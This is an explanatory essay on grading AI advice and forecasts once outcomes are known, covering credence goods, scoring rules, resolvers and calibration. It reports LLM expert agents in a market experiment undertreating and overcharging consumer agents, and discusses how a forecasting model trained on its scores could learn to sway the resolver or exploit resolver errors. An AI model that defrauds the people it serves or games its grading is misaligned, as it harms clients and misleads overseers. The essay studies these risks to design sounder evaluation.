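# Grading AI advice and forecasts after the outcome is known

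## What waiting for the outcome can reveal

Grading advice by its outcome means recording what an adviser said, waiting to see whether the forecast came true or how the patient, case or plan fared, and then scoring the advice against that result. Weather forecasters have long judged their own work this way. The method matters for AI because people now ask AI systems questions they would once have taken to a doctor, a lawyer or an analyst, and they often cannot tell whether the answer is any good. The companies that train and test these systems have the same difficulty. Even if nobody can judge an answer today, the result may show in six months whether it was good.

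How much we can learn by waiting for the outcome depends on which quality of the advice we want to judge. Economists have had terms for these different kinds of quality for about fifty years.

### Search, experience and credence attributes

In 1970 the economist Phillip Nelson divided the qualities of a good into search attributes, which a buyer can determine by inspection before paying, and experience attributes, which a buyer can judge only after using the good. Nelson (1974), in *Advertising as Information*, gave the style of a dress as an example of the first and the taste of canned tuna as an example of the second. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added credence attributes, which a buyer cannot judge even after use, at least not at reasonable cost. Their typical example was the repair service, according to a survey of the later literature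 by Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*. Canned tuna has a credence attribute too, because a buyer cannot tell by eating it whether the crew caught the fish by dolphin-friendly methods.

One answer from a chatbot can have search, experience and credence attributes. Suppose somebody asks why a laptop keeps shutting down, and the chatbot recommends cleaning the fan and buying a new battery. Whether the instructions are in plain English is a search attribute. Whether the shutdowns stop after the user does both is an experience attribute. Whether the laptop needed the battery is a credence attribute, because the user can't tell from a working laptop whether cleaning the fan would have been enough.

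The battery and the dolphins illustrate two senses of the term "credence good". Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011), in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, point out that economists have used it both for cases where the buyer sees the benefit of what they got but does not know what they needed, and for cases where the buyer knows what they want but never sees whether they got it. The difference matters for grading because the laptop's owner can at least see whether the machine runs, while the tuna eater will have no evidence, however long they wait, unless somebody inspects the boats.

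The boundary between experience and credence attributes can move because it depends on what counts as a reasonable cost of checking. Suppose a chatbot warns a homeowner that the roof will leak within two winters. Checking the warning that day would take a surveyor, but after two winters the homeowner can just look at the ceiling. Waiting has turned a credence attribute into an experience attribute at almost no expense.

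Following advice can remove the evidence needed to grade it. A homeowner who ignores advice to replace a roof can see whether it leaks, but one who replaces it will never know whether the old roof would have leaked. *Equilibrium Information in Credence Goods* (Liu and Ma, 2022) includes this problem in its model of repair markets. In the model, a consumer who refuses a repair eventually learns how large the loss was, but only once the repair is no longer feasible, while a consumer who accepts the repair never learns.

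### Four conditions

Waiting works only if the outcome arrives soon enough to be useful, somebody can observe it, and the grader can trace it to the advice and tell good judgment from luck.

How long a grader can usefully wait depends on the feedback lag, the time between giving advice and learning the outcome used to grade it. If the lag is ten years, the AI model that gave the advice may no longer be in use by the time the outcome is known. But a grader who stops early will pass advice that fails later.

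Tracing an outcome to advice requires some idea of the counterfactual outcome, meaning what would have happened if the adviser had given, or the client had followed, different advice. It also requires attention to confounders, which are factors that affect both which advice people follow and how things turn out for them.

A rain forecast does well on nearly all of this. A forecaster gives a 70 per cent chance of rain for tomorrow, the lag is a day and a gauge records the result. Tracing is no trouble, since the forecast leaves the weather alone and the counterfactual outcome is simply the actual one. Luck is the one obstacle. A dry day proves very little against a forecaster who gave dry weather three chances in ten. But forecasts come daily, and numbers help. Over 100 such forecasts, a forecaster whose 70 per cent means 70 per cent should see about 70 wet days, with a standard deviation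 of √(100 × 0.7 × 0.3), or about 4.6, if the days are independent. Fifty wet days would fall more than four standard deviations short, and nobody would blame that on luck. (Wet days tend to cluster, so the true spread is wider and the grader needs more days than this sum suggests.)

Suppose an AI system recommends a blood-pressure drug to prevent a patient from having a stroke. The patient's blood pressure may fall within weeks, but the stroke might be fifteen years away or might never come. A prevented stroke is hard to observe, because a patient who stays well might have stayed well without the drug. Comparing patients who took the drug with those who did not is confounded, because doctors prescribe such drugs to people already at higher risk, who could have more strokes than everyone else even if the drug works. Randomised trials and other ways of estimating counterfactual outcomes can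 deal with much of this, though a trial evaluates the drug, not whether recommending it was right for this patient. Luck also affects who has a stroke, so one patient's outcome shows almost nothing about whether the advice was good.

Advice about a contract clause is harder to grade than the drug example in some respects and easier in one. Suppose an AI system advises a small firm to insert a clause capping the damages it could owe a customer. The grader may have to wait for the whole life of the contract. If no dispute arises, there is hardly an outcome to observe, and an outsider can't tell whether the clause deterred the customer from suing or there was never anything to sue about. If the parties settle a dispute in private, an outside grader may learn nothing. If the case reaches judgment, though, the effect of the advice is easier to trace than it was for the drug, because a judge who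 enforces the cap will normally give written reasons linking the clause to the result. Even then, there may be too few judgments to grade the adviser. If one contract in fifty ends in a dispute decided by the clause, an adviser with 100 contracts can expect two graded outcomes, which are too few to separate a good adviser from a mediocre one because each depends partly on the luck of which judge and which facts were involved.

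The rain forecast is easy to grade because nobody can change the weather by acting on it. Most advice can affect the outcome. When a client follows a recommendation, the grader sees what happened next but not what would have happened if the client had ignored it.

### What the client of a mechanic never learns

Dulleck and Kerschbamer's analysis shows which mistakes this hides. They distinguish undertreatment, where the client needs an expensive intervention but gets a cheap one that does not work, from overtreatment, where a cheap intervention would have been enough but the client gets an expensive one whose extra benefit does not cover its extra cost. (Overcharging, a separate abuse, is doing the cheap job and billing for the expensive one.) Their example is a broken-down car that may need only a motor adjustment or a whole new engine.

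| What the car needs | What the mechanic does | What the client sees |
|---|---|---|
| Adjustment | Adjustment | The car runs |
| Adjustment | New engine | The car runs |
| New engine | Adjustment | The car fails |
| New engine | New engine | The car runs |

A client learns that the mechanic did too little if the car still fails, but as Dulleck and Kerschbamer observe, a client whose car runs cannot tell whether the mechanic did the right amount of work or too much.

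Suppose half of all cars need a new engine and the rest need only an adjustment, and three mechanics are graded by the share of their cars that run afterwards. The first mechanic diagnoses each car correctly and does the repair it needs. The second fits a new engine every time. The third only makes adjustments, so half of that mechanic's cars still don't run. This grading exposes the third mechanic's undertreatment, but the honest mechanic and the overtreater get the same grade because all of their cars run.

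That result assumes perfect diagnosis, as the basic model does. The problem gets worse when diagnosis is slightly imperfect. If the honest mechanic misses one serious fault in ten, 5 per cent of their clients (a tenth of the half who needed an engine) come back with a car that fails. The overtreater, who never relies on a diagnosis, still has a clean record and now ranks first. An AI adviser ranked only by whether the client's problem went away would seem to have the same incentive to recommend an extra scan or a longer course of tablets.

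Counting the cost as well helps the grader only partly, because a large bill shows that the client paid a lot but not whether the client had to. Finding overtreatment generally requires evidence other than the individual result. Dulleck and Kerschbamer begin with the folk advice that a car owner should ask the mechanic to put the replaced part in the boot. Inspecting the old part gives the client evidence about the original fault that the running car does not supply. They also cite a Swiss study of seven major operations, in which the average person's chance of having one was a third higher than that of a doctor or a member of a doctor's family. This comparison can suggest overtreatment without a verdict on any single operation, though doctors' families may simply be healthier.

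Failures are not conclusive evidence either. *Credence Goods and Fraudulent Experts* describes a wisdom tooth that starts to hurt although it was in perfect condition at the last check-up, so the toothache does not prove that the dentist left something undone. Its examples of overtreatment are brake shoes changed too early, which work just as well as brake shoes changed on time, and a patient who is fine after losing a healthy appendix. Waiting still exposes undertreatment better than overtreatment, because a toothache at least gives the patient a reason to ask questions, while the unnecessary operation gives none.

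### Experiments with liability and reputation

If outcomes reveal some misconduct, making sellers answer for outcomes should improve their behaviour. Dulleck and colleagues tested this in a laboratory with 936 students, in groups of four buyers and four sellers who traded for 16 rounds. Each buyer had an even chance of needing the major treatment or the minor one, and only the seller knew which. A solved problem was worth 10 points to the buyer. The major treatment cost the seller 6 points and the minor one 2, and anyone who stayed out of a trade got 1.6. Buyers saw their payoff after every round and could tell from it whether the treatment had worked, so feedback was almost immediate.

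With no safeguards, buyers traded 45 per cent of the time, and sellers undertreated 53 per cent of the buyers who needed the major treatment. The market achieved 18 per cent of the possible gains from trade. Under liability, trade rose to 82 per cent and the gains to 84 per cent. Overcharging fell from 88 to 75 per cent, but the difference was not statistically significant.

These effects are large, but under "liability" the rules of the game made undertreatment impossible. No buyer had to notice a failure, trace it to the seller and prove it in court. The result therefore better indicates what liability could achieve if outcomes were perfectly observable and attributable than what it achieves in practice.

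Reputation is closer to ordinary outcome grading, since it leaves buyers to draw their own conclusions. When Dulleck and colleagues let buyers recognise sellers from earlier rounds, trade rose from 45 to 63 per cent and overcharging fell from 88 to 62 per cent, but undertreatment stayed at 56 per cent and the gain in efficiency was not significant. Earlier experiments by Huck, Lünser and Tyran, which modelled an experience good, had found that reputation did raise efficiency. The results may differ partly because buyers in Dulleck and colleagues' experiment learned little from each round. They did react to undertreatment, since in the markets without liability they traded in 32 per cent of the rounds that followed it, compared with 57 per cent after a treatment that worked. But a buyer who needed only the minor treatment could not be undertreated, and so learned nothing about the seller's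 willingness to undertreat.

The most informative figures come from markets where sellers had to bill for the treatment they gave, so they could not overcharge. Reputation raised overtreatment in these markets from 5 to 12 per cent. Undertreatment fell from 60 to 38 per cent, though that drop was not significant on its own. With both reputation and competition between sellers, undertreatment was 36 per cent and overtreatment 19 per cent, and both changes were significant. Competition alone also raised overtreatment, to 13 per cent, so reputation is not the whole explanation. Still, one would expect sellers to shift this way if buyers can punish undertreatment but cannot detect overtreatment.

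Erlei and Meub (2026), in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, ran nearly the same game with AI agents on both sides, using OpenAI's GPT-5.1. Four expert agents competed for four consumer agents. The experts' prompts gave them either no objective or an instruction to pursue their own payoff, fairness, or the total payoff of both parties. In 600 one-shot markets, every consumer again entered the market under liability. Without any safeguard, consumers avoided all experts except those instructed to maximise the total payoff, who charged ruinously low prices. Experts with no stated objective behaved like the self-interested ones, overcharging when liability left them no other way to gain.

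Erlei and Meub then ran 15 markets of 16 rounds each for every condition, without liability. Reputation did not reliably help. In markets with no other safeguard, experts without a stated objective undertreated in nearly 100 per cent of the relevant cases when they were anonymous and in 87 per cent when consumers could identify them, and consumers' total earnings rose from $103 to $184. Self-interested experts undertreated every time, whether or not consumers could identify them, and reputation cut consumers' earnings from $160 to $55, well below the $102 they would have made by staying out of the market. The consumer agents saw every payoff but kept choosing experts by price. All four conditions for learning from outcomes were about as favourable as a designer could make them, but this did not help because the agents barely used what they learned.

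These results come from one model, a version dated November 2025, under role-playing prompts, and a newer model might well bargain differently. One pattern resembles the students' behaviour. Experts instructed to care about fairness overtreated more when consumers could identify them, by roughly 22 percentage points in the regression estimates, and those instructed to care about the total payoff did so by roughly 11. Erlei and Meub attribute the fairness-minded agents' overtreatment to an effort to even out payoffs between the two sides, so the resemblance may be partly a coincidence.

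## Recording the advice and settling what happened

The buyers in those experiments learned their payoff after every round and had nothing to interpret. Results outside a laboratory are seldom that clear. Two years after following an AI system's recommendation, a firm will know its sales and costs, but its market will have changed for other reasons and its managers will remember the recommendation differently. To grade the advice, someone needs a record, written beforehand, of what the adviser claimed. The grading also requires resolution, which means settling what happened by a stated rule and source.

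### What to write down

Suppose a maker of heat pumps asks an AI system whether to start selling in a neighbouring country. The system replies with a memo: "Enter this market now. Demand is growing fast and the market leader will be slow to respond." A usable record of that advice might look like this.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Date | 11 January 2027 |
| Recommendation | Start selling by 31 March 2027 |
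| Options rejected | Start in early 2028; stay out |
| Result expected under each option | Operating profit of at least €30 million in total over 2027–2029: 55 per cent if the firm enters now, 45 per cent if it waits, 40 per cent if it stays out |
| Source that will settle it | The firm's audited accounts |
| Information available | The model version, the prompt and the documents the firm supplied |
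| Rule for voiding | Void everything if another company buys the firm before 2030; void the forecasts for options the firm does not take |

It is easy to forget to record the rejected options, which are hard to recover later. Without them, a critic in 2030 can compare the result with an alternative that nobody was considering in January 2027. The entry on available information helps a later reviewer judge what the system could have known.

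The date matters most when a grader compares advisers. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) lists forecasts from experts, an online community and several AI systems, with the date of each. One AI system made its forecasts on 16 June, while the community's come from an 11 August snapshot. A grader who ignored the dates would give the community credit for eight extra weeks of news.

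### Why "a serious possibility" has no score

In March 1951 an American intelligence estimate called an attack on Yugoslavia that year "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, in *Words of Estimative Probability*, recalls that a State Department official asked him a few days later what odds the phrase stood for. Kent meant about 65-to-35 in favour of an attack, but the official had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked his colleagues on the Board of National Estimates, who had all agreed to the wording, and their odds ranged from about 20-to-80 to 80-to-20.

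No attack came. The Brier score is the squared difference between a stated probability and the outcome, coded 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower is better. The colleague who meant 20 per cent would have scored 0.04, Kent 0.42, and the colleague who meant 80 per cent 0.64. The sentence they all approved cannot be scored, because nobody can tell which of these forecasts it expressed.

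Kent's remedy was a fixed vocabulary. "Almost certain" would mean 93 per cent, give or take 6, and "probable" 75 per cent, give or take 12. "Chances about even" sat in the middle, with "probably not" at 30 per cent and "almost certainly not" at 7 below it. This was a large improvement. Wark surveyed readers for a companion paper, *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, and found that they already agreed fairly well about "probable", though much less about other phrases. But Kent's "probable" still covers everything from 63 to 87 per cent. If the event occurs, the Brier score is 0.137 at the low end of that range and 0.017 at the high end, so a grader needs the exact number.

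Kent reserved the word "possible", used on its own, for events that were neither certain nor impossible and whose odds the analysts could not estimate. This use is honest, but a grader cannot score it because no outcome could count against it. A grading scheme can let an adviser give no probability, provided the grader counts how often the adviser does so.

Some of Kent's colleagues, whom he called the "poets", resisted putting numbers on estimates, and one accused him of giving language "a bogus precision". The objection has some force, because an AI system's 55 per cent may be no better founded than "fairly likely". But scoring many such numbers would show whether that is so, and the managers can keep reading the prose while the grader uses the number.

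### Turning "enter this market now" into five claims

Words that aren't about probability can be vague too. *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a 2016 bet on whether some restaurant would regularly sell a dish made mainly of cultured meat for under $100 by the end of 2021. As the deadline approached, it was unclear what counted as selling "regularly", or even as a "restaurant", and the two sides needed an arbiter.

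The heat-pump memo has the same trouble with "now", "growing fast" and "slow to respond". Here are five claims, drawn from the memo and the record, that a stranger could settle:

1. The national statistics office will report at least 120,000 heat-pump installations in the country for 2027 (80 per cent).
2. If the firm enters by 31 March 2027, the market leader's list price for its 8-kilowatt model will be no more than 10 per cent lower on 31 December 2027 than on the date of the memo (70 per cent).
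3. If the firm enters by 31 March 2027, its operating profit over 2027–2029 will total at least €30 million (55 per cent).
4. If the firm enters in the first quarter of 2028 instead, its profit will reach the same total (45 per cent).
5. If the firm stays out until 2030, its profit will reach the same total (40 per cent).

The AI system has to supply these probabilities and agree to the thresholds when it gives the advice, because anyone who sets the threshold in 2030 will already know whether €30 million would make the memo look good.

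None of the five claims is the recommendation itself, which is that entering now is better than waiting or staying out. The firm can take only one option, so only one of claims 3, 4 and 5 will have an outcome. If it enters and makes €34 million, claim 3 is true, but waiting might have brought in €50 million. The advice could also have been right even if claim 3 is false, for example if the firm makes €20 million by entering and would have made €10 million by staying out.

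The online forecasting platform Metaculus has the same problem with its "conditional pairs", which ask for the probability of one event if another happens and if it does not. Once the condition is settled, Metaculus annuls the forecast for the case that did not occur instead of scoring it. The unscored forecasts still belong in the record because they show how much better the adviser expected its recommendation to do than the alternative. In the memo, the forecast for entering the market was ten percentage points higher than the forecast for waiting, which is a much weaker claim than "enter this market now" suggests.

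Writing claims like these by hand is slow, and AI agents can now do much of the work. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) started from 2,500 texts, mostly news articles, and had agents with web access propose 14,073 questions whose general meaning was clear but whose wording was too loose to settle. A second set of agents rewrote each question with exact criteria. Further agents then rated the questions for quality, ambiguity and whether an agent could resolve them, and 1,499 remained after this filter and the removal of duplicates. Web access mattered because models in earlier trials without it wrote outdated questions, such as whether a space mission would fly by the end of 2025 when its operators had already postponed it to 2026.

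Outside forecasters read 149 of the finished questions. They accepted 75 per cent, marked 17 per cent as trivial or uninteresting, and rejected 8 per cent as ambiguous or otherwise flawed. Trivial questions are a particular danger when grading advice, because an adviser that chooses its own claims can fill its record with safe ones. Bosse and colleagues noticed that questions about whether a large institution will do something it has announced within three months are trivial in this way, because they almost always resolve to no.

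Exact criteria can also measure the wrong thing. *Ambiguity in prediction market resolution is harmful* uses a market on the exchange Kalshi, in which many traders lost money, to illustrate how hard it is to write unambiguous criteria that also match the headline question. Claim 3 has this weakness. The firm could reach €30 million by halving its research budget, and the auditors would confirm the figure, but few people would call that a successful entry.

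### Official data, human panels and language models

The resolver is whoever carries out the resolution. For claim 1, the resolver may only need to look up a figure. Official data are easy to use and usually outside the adviser's control, but agencies count only some things, and they revise their figures or stop publishing them. Metaculus therefore lets a question specify that final results can overturn an early resolution. If a source disappears, Metaculus administrators try to find an equivalent unless the question rules that out.

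A human panel can settle claims that no agency tracks, such as whether the market leader was "slow to respond". Metaculus appoints Resolution Councils of one or more people for questions it considers especially important. Human resolution is slow, though. Bosse and colleagues hired an expert forecaster to resolve 100 of their questions carefully, and each took 13 minutes on average, even with AI assistance. At that rate, all 1,499 questions would have taken about 325 hours. Under its *Question Writing* guidance, Metaculus rejects most questions that would need more than about 15 minutes of an administrator's effort.

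A language model with access to later sources costs far less. The resolver that Bosse and colleagues built used three agents running Google's Gemini 3 Pro, and one running Anthropic's Opus 4.5 to break ties. When they compared its answers with the expert's on the 100 questions, they found four errors: one yes that should have been no, one no that should have been yes, and two answers to questions that it should have annulled. From this they estimate an error rate of 4.9 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.6 to 9.8.

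That figure may be too low for ordinary advice, because every question had already passed a filter for being easy to resolve, and it may be too high for newer models. The kinds of mistake are more informative. One question was whether the US Treasury's sanctions office would add at least five Venezuela-related names to its list under certain orders. The Gemini agents got it wrong because they found no search results reporting the additions and concluded that there were none. A lack of search results would be good evidence that the US had not attacked Greenland, but it is not good evidence that a sanctions database lacks an entry. Most of the agents Bosse and colleagues had tried also could not reliably fill in forms or use a site's own search bar.

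Having several agents vote helps less than you would expect from the number of agents. The two Gemini agents with identical prompts disagreed on 70 questions, while each disagreed with the differently prompted one on 100 or more. Agents that share a model are likely to share its mistakes, and when they all make the same mistake, the vote is unanimous and the error is hidden. A person should therefore review the disputed cases and a random sample of the undisputed ones.

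### Keeping the forecast from the resolver

When an outcome is borderline, a resolver who can see the forecast may lean towards it. Suppose the evidence on a question is evenly balanced and the forecaster has said 0.95. If the resolver goes along with the forecast, the Brier score is 0.0025. If a resolver who has not seen it is equally likely to record yes or no, the expected score is 0.4525, worse than the 0.25 the forecaster would have got by saying 0.5. Overconfidence on unclear questions therefore worsens the forecaster's expected score when the forecast is hidden from the resolver, but can improve it when the forecast is shown.

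The danger grows if the forecaster is a model that learns from its scores, because it could learn to write forecasts that sway the resolver. *Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) trained a model on resolved forecasts and used a separate language model, which the training did not change, to settle what had happened. This resolver could read later news but could not see the forecasts. The paper argues that the resolver's errors therefore add noise without giving the forecaster a reward it can influence. The argument is sound, but the paper does not measure how much difference the separation made or report an error rate for the resolver. It also discarded events that the resolver could not settle with high confidence, which probably tilts the remaining set towards well-reported events.

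The resolver should receive the claim, the criteria and the source, but not the memo or the probabilities, and should have no stake in the answer. Metaculus does not let people resolve questions they wrote. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) shows how easily people can misjudge their own forecasts, even when the mistake is not in their favor. Its author had predicted that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal in 2026, decided a few months later that the prediction had clearly failed, and then found that the outcome was more ambiguous.

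### What resolver error costs

Suppose a resolver records 5 per cent of outcomes wrongly, at random and in both directions. A forecaster gives 0.95 to an event that does occur. With a correct record the Brier score is (1 − 0.95)² = 0.0025, and with a wrong one it is 0.95² = 0.9025. The expected score is

0.95 × 0.0025 + 0.05 × 0.9025 = 0.0475,

which is nineteen times as bad as the forecaster deserved.

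The errors also change which forecast scores best. If an event has probability *p* and the resolver errs at rate *e*, the resolver will record the event as having happened with probability *p*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *p*)*e*. The forecaster does best under the Brier score by reporting that number, because the score uses the recorded outcome. For a 99 per cent event and a 5 per cent error rate, the number is 0.9405 + 0.0005, or about 94 per cent. An honest forecast of 0.99 would have a worse expected score (0.0579) than a forecast of 0.94 (0.0555). The difference is tiny on one question, but a model trained on thousands of questions could learn to make this adjustment.

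Errors in recording outcomes distort the scoring of rare dangers most. At the same error rate, the forecast that scores best on average is 5.9 per cent for a 1 per cent risk and 5.1 per cent for a 0.1 per cent risk, so the scores barely distinguish a risk from one ten times smaller. An adviser who warns clients about unlikely disasters therefore needs a much more accurate resolver than an adviser who forecasts sales does.

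The 4.9 per cent error rate that Bosse and colleagues report would do less harm than this, because only two of their four errors reversed an outcome. With 2 per cent of outcomes reversed, the best report for a 99 per cent event is 97 per cent. Errors can also be asymmetrical. A resolver that misses obscure events, as in the sanctions example, will record too many noes. If it misses 5 per cent of the events that occur and invents none, the best report for a 99 per cent event is still about 94 per cent, but for a 1 per cent event it stays at about 1 per cent. A grader should therefore check a sample by hand and count the errors in each direction. A hundred checks at 13 minutes each take about 22 hours, and the estimate would still be imprecise, as the wide interval around the 4.9 per cent shows.

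Human panels distort forecasts in the same way. Suppose a panel will decide in 2030 whether entering the market was "a success", and the adviser thinks success has a 20 per cent chance. If the adviser expects the panel to recognise 90 per cent of real successes but also to call 20 per cent of failures successes, its best forecast of the panel's verdict is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 34 per cent. A manager who reads that as the chance of real success will think success much more likely than the adviser does.

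### Ambiguous and annulled questions

Some questions should have no outcome recorded. Metaculus leaves two kinds unscored. It calls a question ambiguous if the state of the world is too unclear to settle it, for instance because reports conflict. It annuls a question if the facts are clear but the question itself is flawed, usually because its author assumed something that turned out to be false.

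Metaculus ran a question on whether Facebook would add a feature explaining its news-feed recommendations before 2026. Facebook had already added one before the question opened, but the question's author did not know. Administrators resolved the question as ambiguous, although annulment seems to fit better under the present definitions because the facts were not in doubt. Resolving it as yes would have rewarded forecasters for spotting the author's mistake, when the question was meant to be about the first appearance of such a feature.

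Sources can also fail after a question opens. The expert who checked the 100 questions for Bosse and colleagues annulled three. A US government shutdown had halted data collection for one, which its author could not reasonably have foreseen. For the other two, the sources named in the question did not publish the necessary figures. The heat-pump record should state what happens if the statistics office does not publish its 2027 count, and the date by which the resolver should stop waiting for it.

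Annulment is common even on a professionally run platform. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* report that 30 of the 327 questions in a 2026 tournament for AI forecasters were annulled. Bosse and colleagues estimate that 3.9 per cent of their automatically written questions need annulling, which they present as an improvement on Metaculus' historical rate of about 8 per cent. But the interval around their estimate extends to 8.4 per cent, so the sample does not establish that the automatic questions need annulling less often.

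Their resolver voided only 5 of the 1,499 questions, far too few given that the expert's 3% rate would imply about 45. The Gemini agents on their own would have voided none. A model told to answer yes or no will tend to pick one, so the instructions need to present "void" as a normal result and specify what evidence justifies it.

Voiding questions too freely is also a risk, especially if the adviser has a say. Suppose an adviser gives 80 per cent to each of 100 events and 70 occur, for an average Brier score of 0.22. If it persuades the resolver to void ten of the thirty failures, the score improves to 0.17 and the remaining events occur 78 per cent of the time, almost exactly as forecast. The resolver should therefore make all decisions, including whether to void a question, without seeing the forecasts. Bright Line Watch keeps annulled questions visible in its published record, so an outsider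 can at least count them and see whose scores would have been worse had they been included.

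## Scoring resolved forecasts and comparing advisers

Once a resolver has settled the questions, the grader uses a scoring rule to turn each probability and its outcome into a number. The choice of rule matters because an adviser that knows the rule may score better by reporting something other than what it believes.

### Why the honest forecast scores best

Suppose an adviser believes that a firm has a 70 per cent chance of reaching its profit target. The simplest scoring rule would penalise the adviser by the distance between forecast and outcome, so a forecast of 0.7 would receive a penalty of 0.3 if the firm succeeds and 0.7 if it fails. The adviser would then minimise the expected penalty by forecasting 100 per cent, because an honest 0.7 has an expected penalty of 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42, compared with 0.3 for a forecast of 1.

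Squaring the distance, as the Brier score does, removes the incentive to exaggerate. If the adviser believes *p* and reports *q*, the expected score is

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = *p* − 2*pq* + *q*² = (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

Only the term (*q* − *p*)² depends on the reported probability, and it is smallest, at zero, when *q* = *p*. This makes the scoring rule proper, meaning that forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. Saying 80 per cent for an event whose true chance is 70 per cent worsens the score by 0.01 on average. The remaining term, *p*(1 − *p*), comes from chance, and even a perfect forecaster cannot avoid it.

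The log score is also proper. It is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, so lower is again better. Its expected value is −*p* ln *q* − (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *q*). The slope of this with respect to *q* is −*p*/*q* + (1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*), which is zero only at *q* = *p*.

The two rules differ most in how they treat a confident error. These are the scores for an event that does not happen:

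| Forecast | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 90% | 0.81 | 2.30 |
| 99% | 0.98 | 4.61 |
| 99.9% | 0.998 | 6.91 |
| 100% | 1 | infinite |

Under the Brier score, a wrong forecast of 99.9 per cent scores only 0.018 worse than a wrong forecast of 99 per cent. Under the log score it scores 2.3 worse, the same as the difference between wrong forecasts of 90 and 99 per cent, and a single wrong forecast of 100 per cent makes the adviser's total score infinitely bad. The log score therefore suits advice where the client would act differently on 99 and 99.9 per cent, such as whether two drugs are safe to take together. But it is also far more sensitive to a resolver's mistakes, because one wrongly recorded outcome can outweigh hundreds of good forecasts. A grader who uses it should probably restrict forecasts to a range such as 1 to 99 per cent, and say so beforehand.

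Neither rule guarantees honesty if the adviser cares about something other than its expected score. In a contest where only first place wins a prize, an entrant who exaggerates every forecast will usually finish lower than an honest one but has a better chance of an exceptionally good total score.

### Calibration and discrimination

An average score does not show whether an adviser's probabilities are badly stated or whether it knows too little to tell one case from another. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy worked out how to separate these faults. The grader groups the forecasts by stated probability and then calculates

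Brier score = calibration error − discrimination + uncertainty.

Calibration error is the average squared gap between each group's forecast and the frequency with which its events happened. Discrimination is the average squared gap between each group's frequency and the overall frequency, so it is large when an adviser sorts likely events from unlikely ones. (Murphy called it "resolution", which already has another meaning in this subject.) Uncertainty is the overall frequency multiplied by one minus that frequency, and it depends only on the events.

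Suppose an AI system forecasts whether each of 100 building projects will finish on time, and half of them do.

| Forecast | Projects | Finished on time | Frequency | Squared gap from forecast | Squared gap from overall 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40 | 8 | 20% | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| 50% | 20 | 10 | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 90% | 40 | 32 | 80% | 0.01 | 0.09 |

Weighting each row by its number of projects gives a calibration error of 0.008 and a discrimination of 0.072. Uncertainty is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so the Brier score is 0.008 − 0.072 + 0.25 = 0.186.

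The system is overconfident, but a client who knows its record can read "90 per cent" as 80 and "10 per cent" as 20. That correction would have lowered its Brier score to 0.178, but it can't add discrimination. An adviser who says 50 per cent about every project has no calibration error but tells the builder nothing, so good calibration alone is a poor reason to hire anyone. High discrimination isn't enough either. If the system had swapped its 10s and 90s, its discrimination would still be 0.072, but its Brier score would be 0.57.

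Luck inflates measured calibration error when the groups are small. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who made these same 100 forecasts would show an error of about 0.004 on average, roughly half the AI system's error.

### Baselines and question difficulty

Whether 0.186 is a good score depends on the questions. Suppose an adviser forecasts whether each of 100 bridges will close for repairs this year, and gives every bridge a 10 per cent chance. If ten close, the adviser's Brier score is 0.09, less than half the building forecaster's, even though the adviser did not distinguish one bridge from another.

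Comparing each score with a baseline on the same questions corrects for this. Skill is usually calculated as 1 − (adviser's score / baseline's score). Against a baseline that always states the overall frequency, the building forecaster's skill is 1 − 0.186/0.25, or about 0.26, and the bridge forecaster's is zero. The overall frequency is an easy baseline to beat, though. The adviser needs to beat any market price or published forecast that the client could look up for free.

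Two advisers are harder to compare when they answered different questions. ForecastBench, a public benchmark of AI forecasting, has this problem because it compares current AI systems with forecasts made in 2024 by superforecasters, people with outstanding records in past forecasting tournaments. It reports results on a "Brier Index" where, as the research organisation Epoch AI explains, 100 per cent is perfect and 50 per cent corresponds to an uninformed guess.

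*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous forum analysis, traced the calculation through the benchmark's published code. Half of the questions come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. For these, the main leaderboard measures difficulty by the squared error of the market price on the day forecasts were due, and subtracts that from the forecaster's squared error. A negative result therefore means the forecaster did better than the market. On the 57 market questions from 2024 that have resolved, the superforecasters' Brier score was 0.0830 and the market's was 0.1003, so the superforecasters' adjusted score is −0.0173.

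ForecastBench tested this kind of adjustment on simulated forecasters of known skill. The adjusted ranking had a correlation of 0.91 with the true ranking, compared with 0.64 for the ordinary Brier score. The adjustment assumes that a forecaster's edge over the market is the same on easy and hard questions, but Dominus found in the live data that the average entrant did best relative to the market when the price was near 50 per cent. The gap in performance relative to the market between the most and least certain questions was 0.035, about twice the superforecasters' margin. Among the 90 strongest entries, however, the gap was only 0.013, and correcting for the humans' mix of questions changed their score only from −0.0173 to −0.0179.

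The published index depends partly on question difficulty. To produce it, the code adds the average difficulty of all market questions back to the adjusted score, takes the square root and subtracts the result from one. The superforecasters made no new forecasts between April and August 2026, but their index on market questions fell from 80.3 to 75.6 as harder questions joined the pool. Readers can therefore compare index values only if they are from the same day.

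### How many questions a comparison needs

The cleanest comparison has both advisers answer the same questions. The grader takes the difference between their Brier scores on each question and averages the differences. Suppose the true gap is 0.01, about what an adviser would lose by being ten percentage points off every time, and the differences have a standard deviation of 0.20. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the gap with a two-sided test at the 5 per cent level, the grader needs

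*n* = ((1.96 + 0.84) × 0.20 / 0.01)² = 56² ≈ 3,100 independent questions.

The 1.96 comes from the 5 per cent significance level and the 0.84 from the 80 per cent chance of detection. With 100 questions, the smallest gap the grader could detect with that probability is 0.056.

The number of questions needed falls quickly if the advisers tend to agree, because the differences between their scores then vary less. The interval that Dominus reports for the superforecasters' edge over the market implies that these differences have a standard deviation of about 0.065, in which case about 330 questions would be enough. A grader should therefore estimate the standard deviation from a pilot set before deciding how many questions to collect.

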